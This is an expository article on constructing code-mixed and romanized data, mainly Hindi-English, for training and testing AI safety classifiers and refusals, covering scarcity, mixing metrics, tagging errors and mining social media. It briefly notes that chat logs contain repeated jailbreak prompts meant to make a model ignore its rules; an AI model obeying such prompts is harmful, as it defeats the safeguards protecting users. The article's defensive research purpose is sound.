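# Constructing code-mixed and transliterated data for safety training and testing

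## What this data is and why little of it occurs naturally

Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one sentence or message. People who share several languages often do it in speech and casual writing. Many also type their own language in Latin letters. A Hindi speaker, for example, may type "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") instead of using Devanagari, the script of Hindi books and newspapers. AI systems receive requests in both styles. Developers need examples of both to train and test systems that refuse dangerous requests and classifiers that screen for them, but few safety datasets contain any. Teams therefore search for examples, ask native speakers to write them, or generate them by machine.

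Romanized writing, which uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, is common. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examines WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers sent to a maternal health nonprofit in India. Romanized text made up 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones. The share varies by language. In the labelled sample, native script outnumbered romanized text in Kannada (253 messages to 210) and Marathi (253 to 165). The nonprofit's users don't represent India as a whole, but they were asking a service real questions, so their messages are closer than most public text to what a chatbot receives.

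### One request in four forms

A harmless question shows how the forms differ.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| English | What is the capital of India? |
| Hindi in Devanagari, its native script | भारत की राजधानी क्या है? |
| Romanized Hindi | Bharat ki rajdhani kya hai? |
| Romanized and mixed | Bharat ki capital kya hai? |

The two romanized versions come from *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026). The third row has the same words as the second, written in another alphabet. Converting text between scripts like this, without translating it, is called transliteration, and converting romanized text back to its native script is called back-transliteration. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a romanized sentence keeps the vocabulary, grammar and register of the Indian language,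 so the Latin letters do not make it English.

The fourth row replaces "rajdhani" with "capital". Hindi still supplies the word order, the verb "hai" and the possessive "ki", which keeps the feminine form that "rajdhani" requires. *Code Mixologist* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from linguistics to describe such mixing. Hindi is the matrix language here, which provides the grammatical frame, and English is the embedded language, which provides words to put into it. The sentence has two switch points, or boundaries between words of different languages, one on each side of "capital".

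Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues reserve "code-switching" for changes of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within one, while *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (Sitaram, Chandu and colleagues, 2019) uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction seldom matters for safety data, since a request can change language either way.

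Real messages are much less tidy than the table. Khullar and colleagues reproduce one that reads "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", from someone asking what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The writer uses an English noun in a Hindi sentence, shortens "karna" (to do) to "krna" and "nahin" (not) to "ni", and spells "kya" (what) two ways. Everyday romanized Hindi has no standard spelling, so anyone who constructs it has to decide how much of this variation to reproduce.

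Mixing and romanization are also independent. A person can romanize pure Hindi, or write the English word "capital" in Devanagari inside a Hindi sentence. A tester who compares only the first and last rows of the table cannot tell whether a model failed because of the Hindi, the spelling or the mixing, which is the reason to make all four versions.

### What a safety item contains

An item in a safety dataset consists of a request, a label that marks it as harmful or harmless (often with a category of harm), and the behaviour the developer expects, such as answering or refusing. The question about India's capital would have the label "harmless" and the expected behaviour "answer". A seed prompt is an existing labelled request that a team starts from. Paired forms are versions of the seed prompt that share its label and differ only in script or language mix.

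Training items are meant to change a system's behaviour. A guard model, which is a classifier that screens requests or responses for harm, can learn from requests and labels alone, whereas a chat model usually also needs a suitable response to imitate. Training benefits from many examples, and one way to get more is to write each item in several forms. *BanglaShield* (2026) trains its guard model on 7,172 items in three forms each, or 21,516 in all. The training set must also include harmless mixed requests, because if every mixed example were harmful, a classifier could learn to treat mixing as a sign of harm.

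Test items are used for measurement. There can be fewer of them than training items, but they must stay out of training in every form, because a model that has trained on the Devanagari version of a request has in effect already trained on the romanized one. Errors also matter more in test items. Suppose 100 harmful requests draw 10 unsafe responses in English and 25 in mixed form, so the attack success rates are 10% and 25% and the safety gap is 15 points. If the conversion had garbled five of the mixed requests into innocent questions, and a grader had wrongly counted the helpful answers as unsafe, those errors would account for a third of the gap.

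### Why there is so little of it

Text that mixes languages is plentiful, but little of it consists of requests that have reliable safety labels and that researchers are allowed to read and share. This shortage has several causes that compound one another.

Harmful requests are rare in any language. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of the users' messages, and 88.51% of those were sexual, which leaves roughly 0.7% of messages flagged only on other grounds.

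Other collections have lower rates, though none is a representative sample of ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues put the share at 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose conversations come largely from a website for comparing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these as evaluation sessions with many adversarial and explicit prompts, so the figure may well be too high for everyday use. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered conversations that users had chosen to publish as links, and the same classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages. This figure may be too low, because people presumably don't publish conversations they would rather hide.

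Language reduces the supply further. English accounts for 61.8% of the conversations in ShareChat and Japanese for 18.0%, with every other language under 3%. Suppose Hindi, in all its forms, made up 3% of a log of one million user messages, which is a generous estimate. At WildChat's rates, about 1,800 of those 30,000 messages would be flagged, about 200 of them for something other than sexual content. Those 200 would be spread across different scripts, degrees of mixing and categories of harm. This calculation also assumes that a classifier works equally well on mixed text, which is doubtful because most models scored below 50% at detecting harm in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanized instructions that mix Indian languages with English.

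Few outsiders can see such a log. Zhao and colleagues describe datasets of real use as "mostly proprietary", and the companies that hold them have good reasons to be cautious about sharing them. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that WildChat users disclosed identifiable details about themselves and other people, even though they had agreed to publication. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran automated classifiers over users' conversations without human review. This protects users but cannot produce the labelled dataset a safety team needs, because somebody has to read each request to label it with confidence.

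Removing personal details before release is probably harder in romanized text too. Zhao and colleagues list ten languages for this step, none of them Indian, and a lowercase word such as "asha" may be a woman's name or the Hindi for "hope". The shortage must also affect some groups more than others, although no source here measures this. A company with many Indian users already holds large numbers of romanized requests, subject to its own privacy rules, while a university group starts with almost none.

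Public posts are the obvious substitute. Most datasets for work on generating mixed text draw on them, according to *HinGE* (2021), which also calls the text noisy. Only a small share of posts are mixed. Sitaram and colleagues cite a study that found about 3.5% of tweets were mixed, and *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) reports 4.9% for 331,468 Telegram comments and online reviews from Kazakhstan. A larger problem is that comments and reviews are seldom requests. Direct evidence for this is limited and old. *Is Twitter a Good Place for Asking Questions?*, a study from 2011, found that rhetorical and factual questions were the most common kinds on Twitter, and a rhetorical question does not ask for help. The rest is inference, but it seems safe, because people who want help with a crime have good reason not to ask in public. Social media does contain plenty of abuse in mixed language, but insulting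 someone is different from asking for help writing an insult, and the two need different labels and responses.

Much mixed text is also lost when people build text collections. They sort web pages with language identifiers, and Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, observe that nearly all general-purpose identifiers assume one language per text, so pipelines ignore or discard mixed text. Burchell and colleagues adapted one such identifier to return several languages for a sentence. It identified exactly the right languages for 92.6% of sentences in a monolingual test set, but for only 2.1% in a Turkish-English set where almost every sentence was mixed. A model they designed for the purpose reached only 6.7% on the Turkish-English set. The training data for both models contained no romanized Indian languages.

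Researchers sometimes remove mixed text deliberately. For *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) wanted single-language text to test how one language affects the learning of another, so they dropped every sentence with a Code-Mixing Index above 5. This index is 0 when all the words belong to one language and 20 for "Bharat ki capital kya hai?", where one word in five is English, so the threshold excludes even light mixing. For Indonesian, they removed about 48 million sentences and kept 64 million. Some of the removed sentences were probably flagged wrongly, since automatic tools confuse borrowed words with real switches. In the Kazakh study, a simple rule based on letters flagged 27,628 Telegram messages as mixed, and 460 remained after hand-checking.

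Even existing datasets can be unavailable. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) looked for natural question-answering data in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) but turned to synthetic sentences, partly because the site hosting an existing benchmark was down.

Labelling is the last obstacle. A reader who knows only English may miss the threat in a mixed sentence, or see one where a bilingual reader sees a joke. In *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, two native bilingual speakers who had not written the Hinglish prompts reviewed their components for fluency and natural mixing. Safety work needs people with that skill who also know the harm policy and are willing to read unpleasant material, and they are probably harder to find and more expensive. Language models are not yet a dependable replacement. Sharma and colleagues had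 a model score romanized responses alongside native speakers, and its scores differed from theirs by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one response 10.4 where the native reader gave 3. Each language had only one native reader, so personal taste may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of seven points.

### The routes to more data

Gupta and colleagues describe large-scale generation as a balance among coverage of languages and topics, natural quality, and control over where and how often the language changes. These three considerations also help compare all five routes in use.

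- Mining social media or chat logs yields the spelling and switching of real people, but along with much noise, few requests and no say over the topics.
- Native speakers who write prompts to order bring local knowledge that outsiders lack, at the cost of recruiting, paying and supporting them.
- Rules that swap words in an existing sentence, using a dictionary or an aligned translation, are cheap and allow close control of the mixing, but they may not capture how people actually switch.
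- Language models can rewrite a request in mixed form with little effort and for many language pairs, though the quality is uneven from pair to pair.
- Transliteration changes the letters and leaves the words alone, so the meaning and the label normally survive, but a converter tends to settle on one neat spelling where people use several.

*Going PLACES* (2026) suggests what local writers add. Participants in the Global South wrote 20,533 distinct prompts intended to expose harmful output from image generators, and only 83 of them also appeared in an earlier online challenge with no regional focus. As an example of language models' weakness, Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, cite a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish, the English-based speech of Singapore, but mixed English with Tamil poorly. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is best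 read as a reason to check each language pair separately. *CodeMixBench* (2025), which includes 22 datasets made with GPT-4 Turbo, acknowledges that unexpected quality problems can get past detailed filtering.

Many projects combine methods. BanglaShield used machine translation to supply the words for its substitutions because its creators had no parallel text of the right size and subject. Khullar and colleagues used both natural and constructed data. They found that models classified romanized WhatsApp health messages less accurately than native-script ones, but people who type in Latin letters may also ask about different things. They then had GPT-4o render 453 English medical prompts in both scripts for six languages, which kept the medical content the same. Across five models, performance averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions.

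## Specifying how much and what kind of mixing the data should have

Whatever method a team uses, it first has to decide how the languages should be mixed in the finished text. An instruction such as "make it Hinglish" is too vague, because one writer may put a single English noun in a Hindi sentence while another may write half the message in English. Researchers describe these differences with a few formulas, all of which need a language tag on every word. Many of the formulas' weaknesses come from this tagging.

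### The balance between the languages

The most popular formula is the Code-Mixing Index (CMI):

CMI = 100 × [1 − max(w_i) / (n − u)]

Here n is the number of tokens (words, plus items such as emoticons), and u is the number of tokens that belong to no particular language, such as names and hashtags. The term w_i is the number of words in language i, so max(w_i) is the count for the most frequent language. If no token belongs to a particular language, the score is 0.

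A customer might write to a bank, "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega" ("What will I have to do for this loan?"). The question has seven Hindi words and one English word, "loan", so its CMI is 100 × (1 − 7/8), or 12.5.

In a text with two languages, CMI can't rise above 50, because the more frequent language must supply at least half of the tagged words. A Hindi-English sentence that scores 40 is therefore close to the maximum. With k languages the maximum is 100 × (1 − 1/k), so ten words in ten different languages score 90. No text can reach 100, although *MUTANT* (2023), a dataset of longer Hinglish texts, gives the range as 0 to 100.

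The multilingual index, or M-index, also measures balance. If p_j is the share of words in language j and k is the number of languages, then

M-index = (1 − Σp_j²) / [(k − 1) × Σp_j²]

The M-index runs from 0 for a single language to 1 for an equal split. In the loan question the shares are 7/8 and 1/8, their squares add up to 0.781, and the M-index is (1 − 0.781)/0.781, or 0.28. For a sentence in two languages, the M-index adds nothing to CMI because each can be calculated from the other. If q is the share of the less frequent language, CMI is 100q and the M-index is 2q(1 − q) / [1 − 2q(1 − q)].

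### The number of switches

Both indices ignore word order. Ghosh, Ghosh and Das (2017), in *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text*, illustrate this with two imaginary ten-word sentences. One has five words in the first language followed by five in the second, and the other switches language at every word. Both have a CMI of 50, but the first has one switch point and the second has nine.

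Their real examples show the same problem. A Gujarati speaker's "mari bike ma puncture padayu", about a punctured bike tyre, has two English words, four switch points and a CMI of 40. Another post, a Hindi remark followed by an English one, has only one switch point but a CMI of 47.

The switch-point fraction, which some papers call the integration index or I-index, makes up for this. It divides the number of switch points by the number of boundaries between words. The loan question has two switch points, one on each side of "loan", and seven boundaries, so the fraction is 2/7, or about 0.29.

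Burstiness describes how regularly the switches come. Guzmán, Ricard and colleagues (2017), in *Metrics for Modeling Code-Switching Across Corpora*, borrowed it from the study of complex systems. If m is the average length of an unbroken run of words in one language and σ is the standard deviation of those lengths, then

Burstiness = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

Values near −1 indicate regular switching, and values near 1 indicate switches that cluster unpredictably. The loan question has runs of one, one and six words, so m is 2.67, σ is 2.36 and burstiness is about −0.06. The sign depends on which standard deviation the software uses. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs, gives +0.04. Burstiness also does not distinguish the two ten-word sentences, because the runs within each sentence are all the same length. It is better suited to whole conversations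 than to single requests.

| Text | CMI | M-index | Switch points / boundaries | Burstiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan question | 12.5 | 0.28 | 2 / 7 | −0.06 |
| Ten words in two blocks | 50 | 1 | 1 / 9 | −1 |
| Ten alternating words | 50 | 1 | 9 / 9 | −1 |

### Several formulas with one name

A published CMI means little without its formula, because researchers use the name for at least four different calculations. Gambäck and Das (2016), in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*, extended the original index to take account of switch points. A common descendant appears in Winata (2021), in *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Code-Switched Language and Speech Neural Modeling*. With N words, of which max(t) are in the most frequent language, and P switch points, it is

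CMI = [N − max(t) + P] / N

The loan question scores (8 − 7 + 2)/8 = 0.375, or 37.5 on a scale of 100, which is three times its original score. *CMLFormer* (2025) weights the two parts separately, and weights of one half each would give the loan question 0.1875. *Language Diversity* (2025), a study of African languages online, uses the same name for a different measure, the share of a post's words that appear in an English dictionary. A purely English post therefore scores 1 on this measure but would score 0 on the others. The study reports that 87.1% of its Yoruba posts scored above 0.5, meaning that they were mostly English. Under the original formula, no mixture of two languages could score above the equivalent of 0.5.

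Switch-point fractions vary too, though less. Winata describes the measure as a share of word boundaries, but the printed formula divides by the number of words, which gives the loan question 0.25 instead of 0.29. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of boundaries. It uses the CMI that adds switch points, and reports a CMI of 0.78 and a switch-point fraction of 0.44 for one set of Marathi-English questions. The difference is roughly the share of words outside the main language, so the same questions would probably score around 35 under the original CMI formula.

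*SyMCoM* (Kodali, Goel and colleagues, 2022) lists CMI values for seven Hindi-English datasets. Three lie between 22 and 29, and the other four run from 68 to 133. The original formula can't produce any of those four. The version that adds switch points probably produced the 133, since it can reach just under 150 when the language alternates at every word (50 from the balance and almost 100 from the switches). The column can't be used to rank the datasets because its values may come from different formulas.

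### How the scores compare with human judgement

Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, compared the metrics with human ratings. They drew one sentence at random from each of ten Hinglish datasets, and three people fluent in Hindi and English gave each sentence two ratings from 0 to 10, one for its degree of mixing and one for readability. Srivastava and Singh concluded that the metrics often contradict one another, that human raters also disagree, and that none of the metrics captures readability.

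Their published ratings support CMI more than this suggests. Across the ten sentences, CMI has a correlation of about 0.8 with both the first and second raters' scores for mixing. Its correlation with the third rater's scores is about −0.4, but that rater gave 9 out of 10 to a sentence written entirely in Hindi and may have understood the task differently. Ten sentences are far too few to settle anything, but CMI seems to be a fair guide to how mixed a sentence looks to some readers. It is not a guide to quality, since its correlation with average readability is close to zero.

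One score in the same table doesn't match the formula Srivastava and Singh say they used. They write that they use the version of CMI that includes switch points. With equal weights, that version would give 3 on their ten-point scale for a sentence with five Hindi words, five English words and one switch. The sentence's reported score is 5, which is the result under the original formula.

Shuffling words shows more directly what the metrics miss. Srivastava and Singh swapped "FATHER" and "hospital" in "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge" ("Father will now stay in hospital") and found that all five metrics they tested stayed the same, although the meaning was lost. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example "Going main eating khana school", which no bilingual would write. It has three English words and two Hindi ones, so its CMI is 40. A generator rewarded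 for high CMI could learn to produce sentences like this. Gupta and colleagues recommend CMI only as a first check for whether a model has slipped back into one language. CMI does not measure whether speakers would accept a sentence, and *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models* (2024) collected ratings from people for that purpose.

### Which words switch

Kodali and colleagues designed SyMCoM (Syntactic Measure of Code Mixing) to record which language supplies each part of speech. For nouns, verbs or any other class, the score is

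SyMCoM = (words from L1 − words from L2) / (words from L1 + words from L2)

where L1 and L2 are the two languages. With English as L1, the loan question scores +1 for nouns, because its only noun is English, and −1 for its pronouns, postpositions and verbs, all of which are Hindi. (Postpositions, such as "ke liye", do the work of English prepositions but follow the noun.)

A sentence's overall score is the average of these values, ignoring their signs, weighted by the number of words in each class. The loan question scores 1 because no class contains words from both languages. "Office ka pata kya hai?" ("What is the office's address?") has one English noun and one Hindi noun, so its noun score is 0. The other three words belong to classes that are wholly Hindi, so the overall score is 3/5, or 0.6. A high overall score means that each part of speech comes mostly from one language, though the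 sentence as a whole may still be heavily mixed.

Kodali and colleagues applied SyMCoM to 55,474 mixed sentences from public Hindi-English datasets. Nouns switched most, followed by verbs. Function words, such as pronouns and postpositions, mostly came from one language within a sentence, and the verbs tended to come from that language too, which fits the idea of a matrix language. SyMCoM also separates datasets with similar CMIs. Two datasets had CMIs of 22.68 and 25.26 but average SyMCoM scores of 0.67 and 0.48, so the second mixed languages much more within the same part of speech.

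SyMCoM needs a part-of-speech tagger and a program that labels languages. The tagger used in the SyMCoM paper was about 93% accurate overall but weaker on adverbs, interjections and proper nouns, and the paper recommends using the score only for classes that the tagger recognises reliably. SyMCoM also ignores word order, so it can't detect a shuffled sentence unless the shuffling causes labelling errors.

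### How wrong language tags shift the scores

Srivastava and Singh ran five language identifiers, all available by 2021, on a romanized message about a quiet day at the office, and published the tags alongside a human annotator's. The original CMI formula gives widely different results for these sets of tags. The human annotator tagged nine words as Hindi and eight as English, for a CMI of 47. One program tagged every word as English, for a CMI of 0. Another spread the 17 words over ten languages, including Somali, Czech and Finnish but not Hindi, for a CMI of 71. The human tags are also doubtful. The message opens with "bus office me hn", where "bus" is tagged as English but is almost certainly the Hindi "bas" ("just"). Correcting that one tag lowers the CMI from 47 to 41.

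Such mistakes are easy to make with romanized text because many Hindi words look like English words in Latin letters. For example, "main" can be Hindi for "I", and "me" can be Hindi for "in". Errors can also make text look less mixed than it is. *Creating and Evaluating Code-Mixed Nepali-English and Telugu-English Datasets for Abusive Language Detection* (2025) reports a CMI of 0 for most of its romanized Telugu comments and notes that this probably understates the mixing.

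Words that both languages share cause a difficulty that better software won't remove. Many Hindi speakers use "loan" as an ordinary Hindi word. An annotator who tags it as Hindi lowers the CMI of the loan question from 12.5 to 0 and removes both switch points. *Joining Hands* (2017), which annotated the grammar of Hindi-English tweets, likewise did not count borrowings from English as mixing. This choice can affect the scores of an entire language. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), a collection of African speech, Nigerian Pidgin averages a CMI of only 4.19 because its many words of English origin count as Pidgin.

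Names also need a counting rule. One of the ten sentences that Srivastava and Singh tested says that Rahul drinks green tea when he is dieting. Its published CMI of about 36 fits four English words out of eleven, which requires counting "Rahul" as English. The formula excludes names, which leaves three English words out of ten and a CMI of 30.

### Writing the specification

A writer who receives only the instruction "CMI of about 25" could hand in either of these questions to a bank:

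- "Is loan ke liye apply kaise karna hai?" ("How do I apply for this loan?") has a CMI of 25 and four switch points.
- "Documents required for this loan kya hain?" ("What are the documents required for this loan?") has a CMI of 29 and one switch point.

The first example has an English noun and an English verb, which is combined with the Hindi "karna" (to do), and the rest is Hindi. The second is an English phrase with a short Hindi ending. A model may well handle them differently, so the specification has to state which kind of mixing the data should have and in what proportion.

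The first thing to specify is the matrix language. Counting words is a common way to identify it, and Sitaram and colleagues cite work that found this an adequate approximation, but it fails on some sentences. *A Dataset for Building Code-Mixed Goal Oriented Conversation Systems* (2018) includes a restaurant recommendation that has eleven English words and six Hindi words but a Hindi frame. *GupShup* (2021), a set of Hindi-English conversations, treats a sentence as Hindi if most of its words are Hindi or if it contains any Hindi verb or any Hindi word pair. By that rule, 45,644 sentences were Hindi and 2,934 were English, but a rule this broad will also count some English sentences as Hindi because they contain a Hindi phrase. A safer rule for annotators is to look at the main verb and the function words, and to allow the answer "neither". Bullock, Guzmán and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting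 the presence of a Matrix Language in code-switching*, tested the usual assumption that one language dominates and could separate only some of their four Spanish-English collections on that basis.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues found that native speakers rated generated sentences as more natural when the non-English language supplied the grammar, but models answered questions better when English did. A test set built mainly on English grammar could therefore overstate how capable users would find a model.

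The amounts should come from real text, and an average is not enough to specify them. A hundred requests with a mean CMI of 12.5 could all resemble the loan question, or 25 could be evenly split between the languages and 75 purely Hindi. *A POS Tagger for Code Mixed Indian Social Media Text* (2017) reports a mean CMI of 5.88 for its Hindi-English WhatsApp messages, but only 21% of them were mixed, and those averaged 27.60. In an earlier Hindi-English collection, 80% were mixed, and those averaged 23.37. Mixed messages were about equally dense in both collections, and the overall means differed threefold mainly because the WhatsApp collection had far more unmixed messages. A specification should therefore set the share of mixed items separately from the spread of CMI among them.

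The specification also needs a distribution of switch points. In *AfriSwitch*, Akan had the highest CMI, 28.20, but averaged only 2.89 switch points per utterance, compared with 10.29 for Swahili. *Can we train ASR systems on Code-switch without real code-switch data?* (2025), a study of speech recognition in Singapore, shows how to check a constructed set against a real one. Its artificial Malay-English training data came close to the test recordings on CMI (38.37 against 36.88) and fairly close on the I-index, expressed as a percentage (46.81 against 39.44). The Tamil-English training and test sets had a similar balance of languages, so comparing only that would have missed the difference in I-index, which was 37.33 in training and 6.50 in the test, where speakers switched between sentences.

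Constructed text probably switches languages too often in general. Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos (2026), in *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing*, cite two collections of Spanish-English speech in which speakers switched at 6% and 2% of possible points. In the questions generated by Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, the average was between 9% and 44%, depending on the language pair and method. The comparison is rough, because the speech collections include unmixed stretches and people may type differently from how they talk. Pattichis and colleagues also separate single borrowed words from longer switches, which is worth copying because "loan" in a Hindi sentence is a much smaller change than a full English clause.

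Existing mixed datasets are a poor source for these targets if their creators filtered them by how much mixing each message contained. *Joining Hands* kept only tweets in which the less frequent language supplied at least 30% of the words, a rule that would have excluded the loan question. Even a small sample of messages from the intended users, with language tags checked by hand, is a better source.

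For romanized Hindi-English requests to a bank's chatbot, the specification might read as follows.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Matrix language | Hindi in most items, judged by the main verb and function words; English or neither in the proportion found in the sample |
| Script | Latin letters and Devanagari in the sample's proportions, with its range of spellings |
| Share of mixed items | As in the sample, with unmixed Hindi and English items kept |
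| Density | The sample's spread of CMI among mixed items, by the original formula, in bands such as 1–10, 11–20 and so on |
| Switch points | The sample's spread per item, with single words and longer phrases counted separately |
| Parts of speech | English mainly in nouns, and in verbs that "karna" carries; pronouns and postpositions in Hindi |
| Tagging rules | A written list of borrowed words that count as Hindi; names left out of all counts |

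The last two rows describe items with a Hindi frame and would need rewriting for another language pair. A test of how a model responds to heavier mixing may use equal numbers of items in each band instead of natural proportions, much as Indi-RomCoM grades its instructions by intensity. In either case, the proportions should be the same for harmful and harmless items, so that a classifier can't use the density of mixing as a sign of harm.

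Each item should also include its own measurements, so later users can select or reweight items without tagging them again. *AfriSwitch* publishes CMI and the number of switch points for every utterance, and the speech dataset in *UniCoM* (2025) records the matrix and embedded languages alongside its metrics.

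## Mining mixed and romanized text from social media and chat logs

A specification like the one for the bank's chatbot needs a sample of what people write. Teams usually mine this sample, which means they collect existing text and filter it. They choose a source, tag the language of each word, keep the sentences that are mixed enough, and remove duplicates and personal details. For safety work, people then label the text for harm and check how often their labels agree.

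### From a platform to a set of mixed sentences

Teams usually start with a list of words to search for or a set of pages to collect from. Nayak and Joshi (2022, *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT*) collected tweets that contained common Hindi words and added new words to the list as they found them. Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021, *DravidianCodeMix*) took YouTube comments on trailers for Tamil, Malayalam and Kannada films. Raihan, Tanmoy and colleagues (2023, *Offensive Language Identification in Transliterated and Code-Mixed Bangla*) built TB-OLID, a set of romanized Bangla comments, by gathering over 100,000 comments from the 100 most-followed Facebook pages in Bangladesh and keeping those in Latin letters.

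Dictionaries work poorly for tagging such text because they lack most of the words. *Hate-Alert@DravidianLangTech-EACL2021* (2021) reports that between 83% and 86% of the words in the Dravidian comments were missing from a standard vocabulary. Nayak and Joshi instead trained a tagger in rounds. They labelled about 5,000 sentences, trained a model on them, used its output to label more sentences, corrected the lowest-confidence labels, and trained it again. The final tagger was 98% accurate on unseen test text. *IndicTriMix* (2026) describes a way to make training data for a tagger with less work. It takes Indian-language sentences translated from English and tags a word as English if it also appears in the English original. Scraped comments have no English original, so this rule cannot tag them directly.

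Even an accurate tagger will make some unmixed sentences look mixed. Nayak and Joshi kept sentences with at least two Hindi and two English words, and the sentences in their corpus average about 20 words. If the tagger mislabeled 2% of words at random, about 6% of unmixed 20-word sentences would have two or more errors and pass as mixed. A batch of 200 mixed and 800 unmixed tweets would then yield about 48 false examples along with the 200 real ones. In practice, errors cluster on words such as "main" and "me", so the actual number could be higher or lower.

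Checking by hand catches many of these mistakes. For *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), Sheth, Beniwal and Singh had three bilingual annotators correct an existing language tagger's output, and on average they changed 19% of the tags. They also discarded about 14% of the 29,950 sentences in this task, for example because they used only one language or included a third.

Each team also sets its own threshold for mixing. Sheth and colleagues required a CMI of at least 9, while Raihan and colleagues counted a comment as mixed if it had one English word. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) describes a set of 3,189 tweets chosen for having more than three Hinglish words. The loan question, with one English word and a CMI of 12.5, meets the first two thresholds but not Nayak and Joshi's, so a team that took its style from their corpus would see no such sentences,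 though they are probably common.

Chakravarthi and colleagues removed duplicates before dividing their data, so that no comment appeared in both training and test sets. Romanized text probably needs looser matching, because "kya karna hai" and "kya krna hai" are the same words spelled differently, and exact matching would keep both. Chat logs also contain repeats. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

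### Labelling and agreement

Raihan and colleagues had three doctoral students, all native Bangla speakers, record whether each comment was mixed, whether it was offensive, and whether it targeted an individual, a group or nobody. After a trial on 300 comments to refine the guidelines, at least two of the students labelled each comment and the third settled disagreements.

Raihan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

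κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.72 for the offensive label. If both annotators marked about 48% of comments as offensive, p_e would be about 0.50 and p_o about 0.86, so they would have disagreed on about one comment in seven.

Chakravarthi and colleagues used volunteer annotators, mostly students, who could stop if the comments upset them. They dropped any volunteer who got more than half of a form wrong. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and which allows for items that some annotators did not label. Alpha for offensive language was 0.75 in Tamil, 0.83 in Malayalam and 0.85 in Kannada. By the convention they cite, values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only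 tentative conclusions, so the Tamil labels need more caution.

Some of their disagreements came from dialect. One Malayalam comment used a word for "stupid" that is offensive in some parts of Kerala but means "bad" elsewhere. Other disagreements depended on context. A Tamil comment said the number of dislikes made it obvious who had disliked a trailer, which readers would recognize as a slur on scheduled castes only if they knew the film was about caste. Such comments are very hard to label when a mined dataset leaves out the video or thread.

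### What the main collections contain

Ten students wrote the posts in *OffMix-3L* (2023), which mix Bangla, English and Hindi. The posts were not taken from social media, partly because three-language text is hard to extract and partly to avoid the ethical problems of using public data. The final dataset contains the 1,001 posts, out of 1,734, on which annotators agreed.

| Collection | Source | Size | Harm labels |
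|---|---|---|---|
| L3Cube-HingCorpus | Hindi-English tweets | 52.93 million sentences | None |
| COMI-LINGUA | Hindi-English text from news sites, digital archives and earlier datasets | 125,613 items across five tasks | None |
| DravidianCodeMix | YouTube comments mixing English with Tamil, Malayalam or Kannada | 43,919 Tamil, 20,010 Malayalam and 7,772 Kannada comments labelled for offence | Offensive or not, and the target |
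| TB-OLID | Facebook comments in romanized Bangla | 5,000 comments, 2,041 of them mixed | Offensive or not, and the target |
| OffMix-3L | Posts written by students | 1,001 posts | Offensive or not |

COMI-LINGUA has about 25,000 items per task, and two of its tasks have exactly the same number of items and the same average CMI, so they probably use the same sentences. L3Cube-HingCorpus also comes in Devanagari, but a transliteration model produced that version, so it doesn't show how people write in that script.

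### Abusive comments and harmful requests

None of these labels shows what a chatbot should refuse, because that depends on what the answer would help somebody do. An offence label describes only the language of a message. A frustrated customer might write, "Yeh phone bakwaas hai, reset kaise karu?" ("This phone is rubbish, how do I reset it?"). With a swear word added, the message would count as offensive under TB-OLID's guidelines, but a chatbot should still answer it. A polite request for help breaking into someone's bank account contains no offensive language, but the chatbot should refuse it.

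Using TB-OLID's labels directly would turn 2,381 offensive comments into examples of requests to refuse, although most such comments don't request anything. A chat model trained on them could learn to refuse anyone who is rude. The labels also group threats with insults and profanity. They are better suited to training a guard model that checks whether a chatbot's own response is abusive.

Labels can lose their original meaning when other researchers reuse them. *CodeMixBench* includes TB-OLID's 1,000 test comments as a Bangla-English sentiment task, but TB-OLID's labels mark offensive language, and a comment can be negative without being offensive. About 59% of TB-OLID's comments also contain no English, only romanized Bangla.

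### How many mixed requests are in public chat logs

Chat logs avoid this mismatch because they contain real requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) mentions code-switching as one of the prompt patterns in WildChat, but Zhao and colleagues, who built WildChat, do not say how many prompts are mixed. Their software assigned one language to each turn (a user's message and the chatbot's reply), so its labels can't show which messages are mixed. The software may also have labelled some romanized messages as English.

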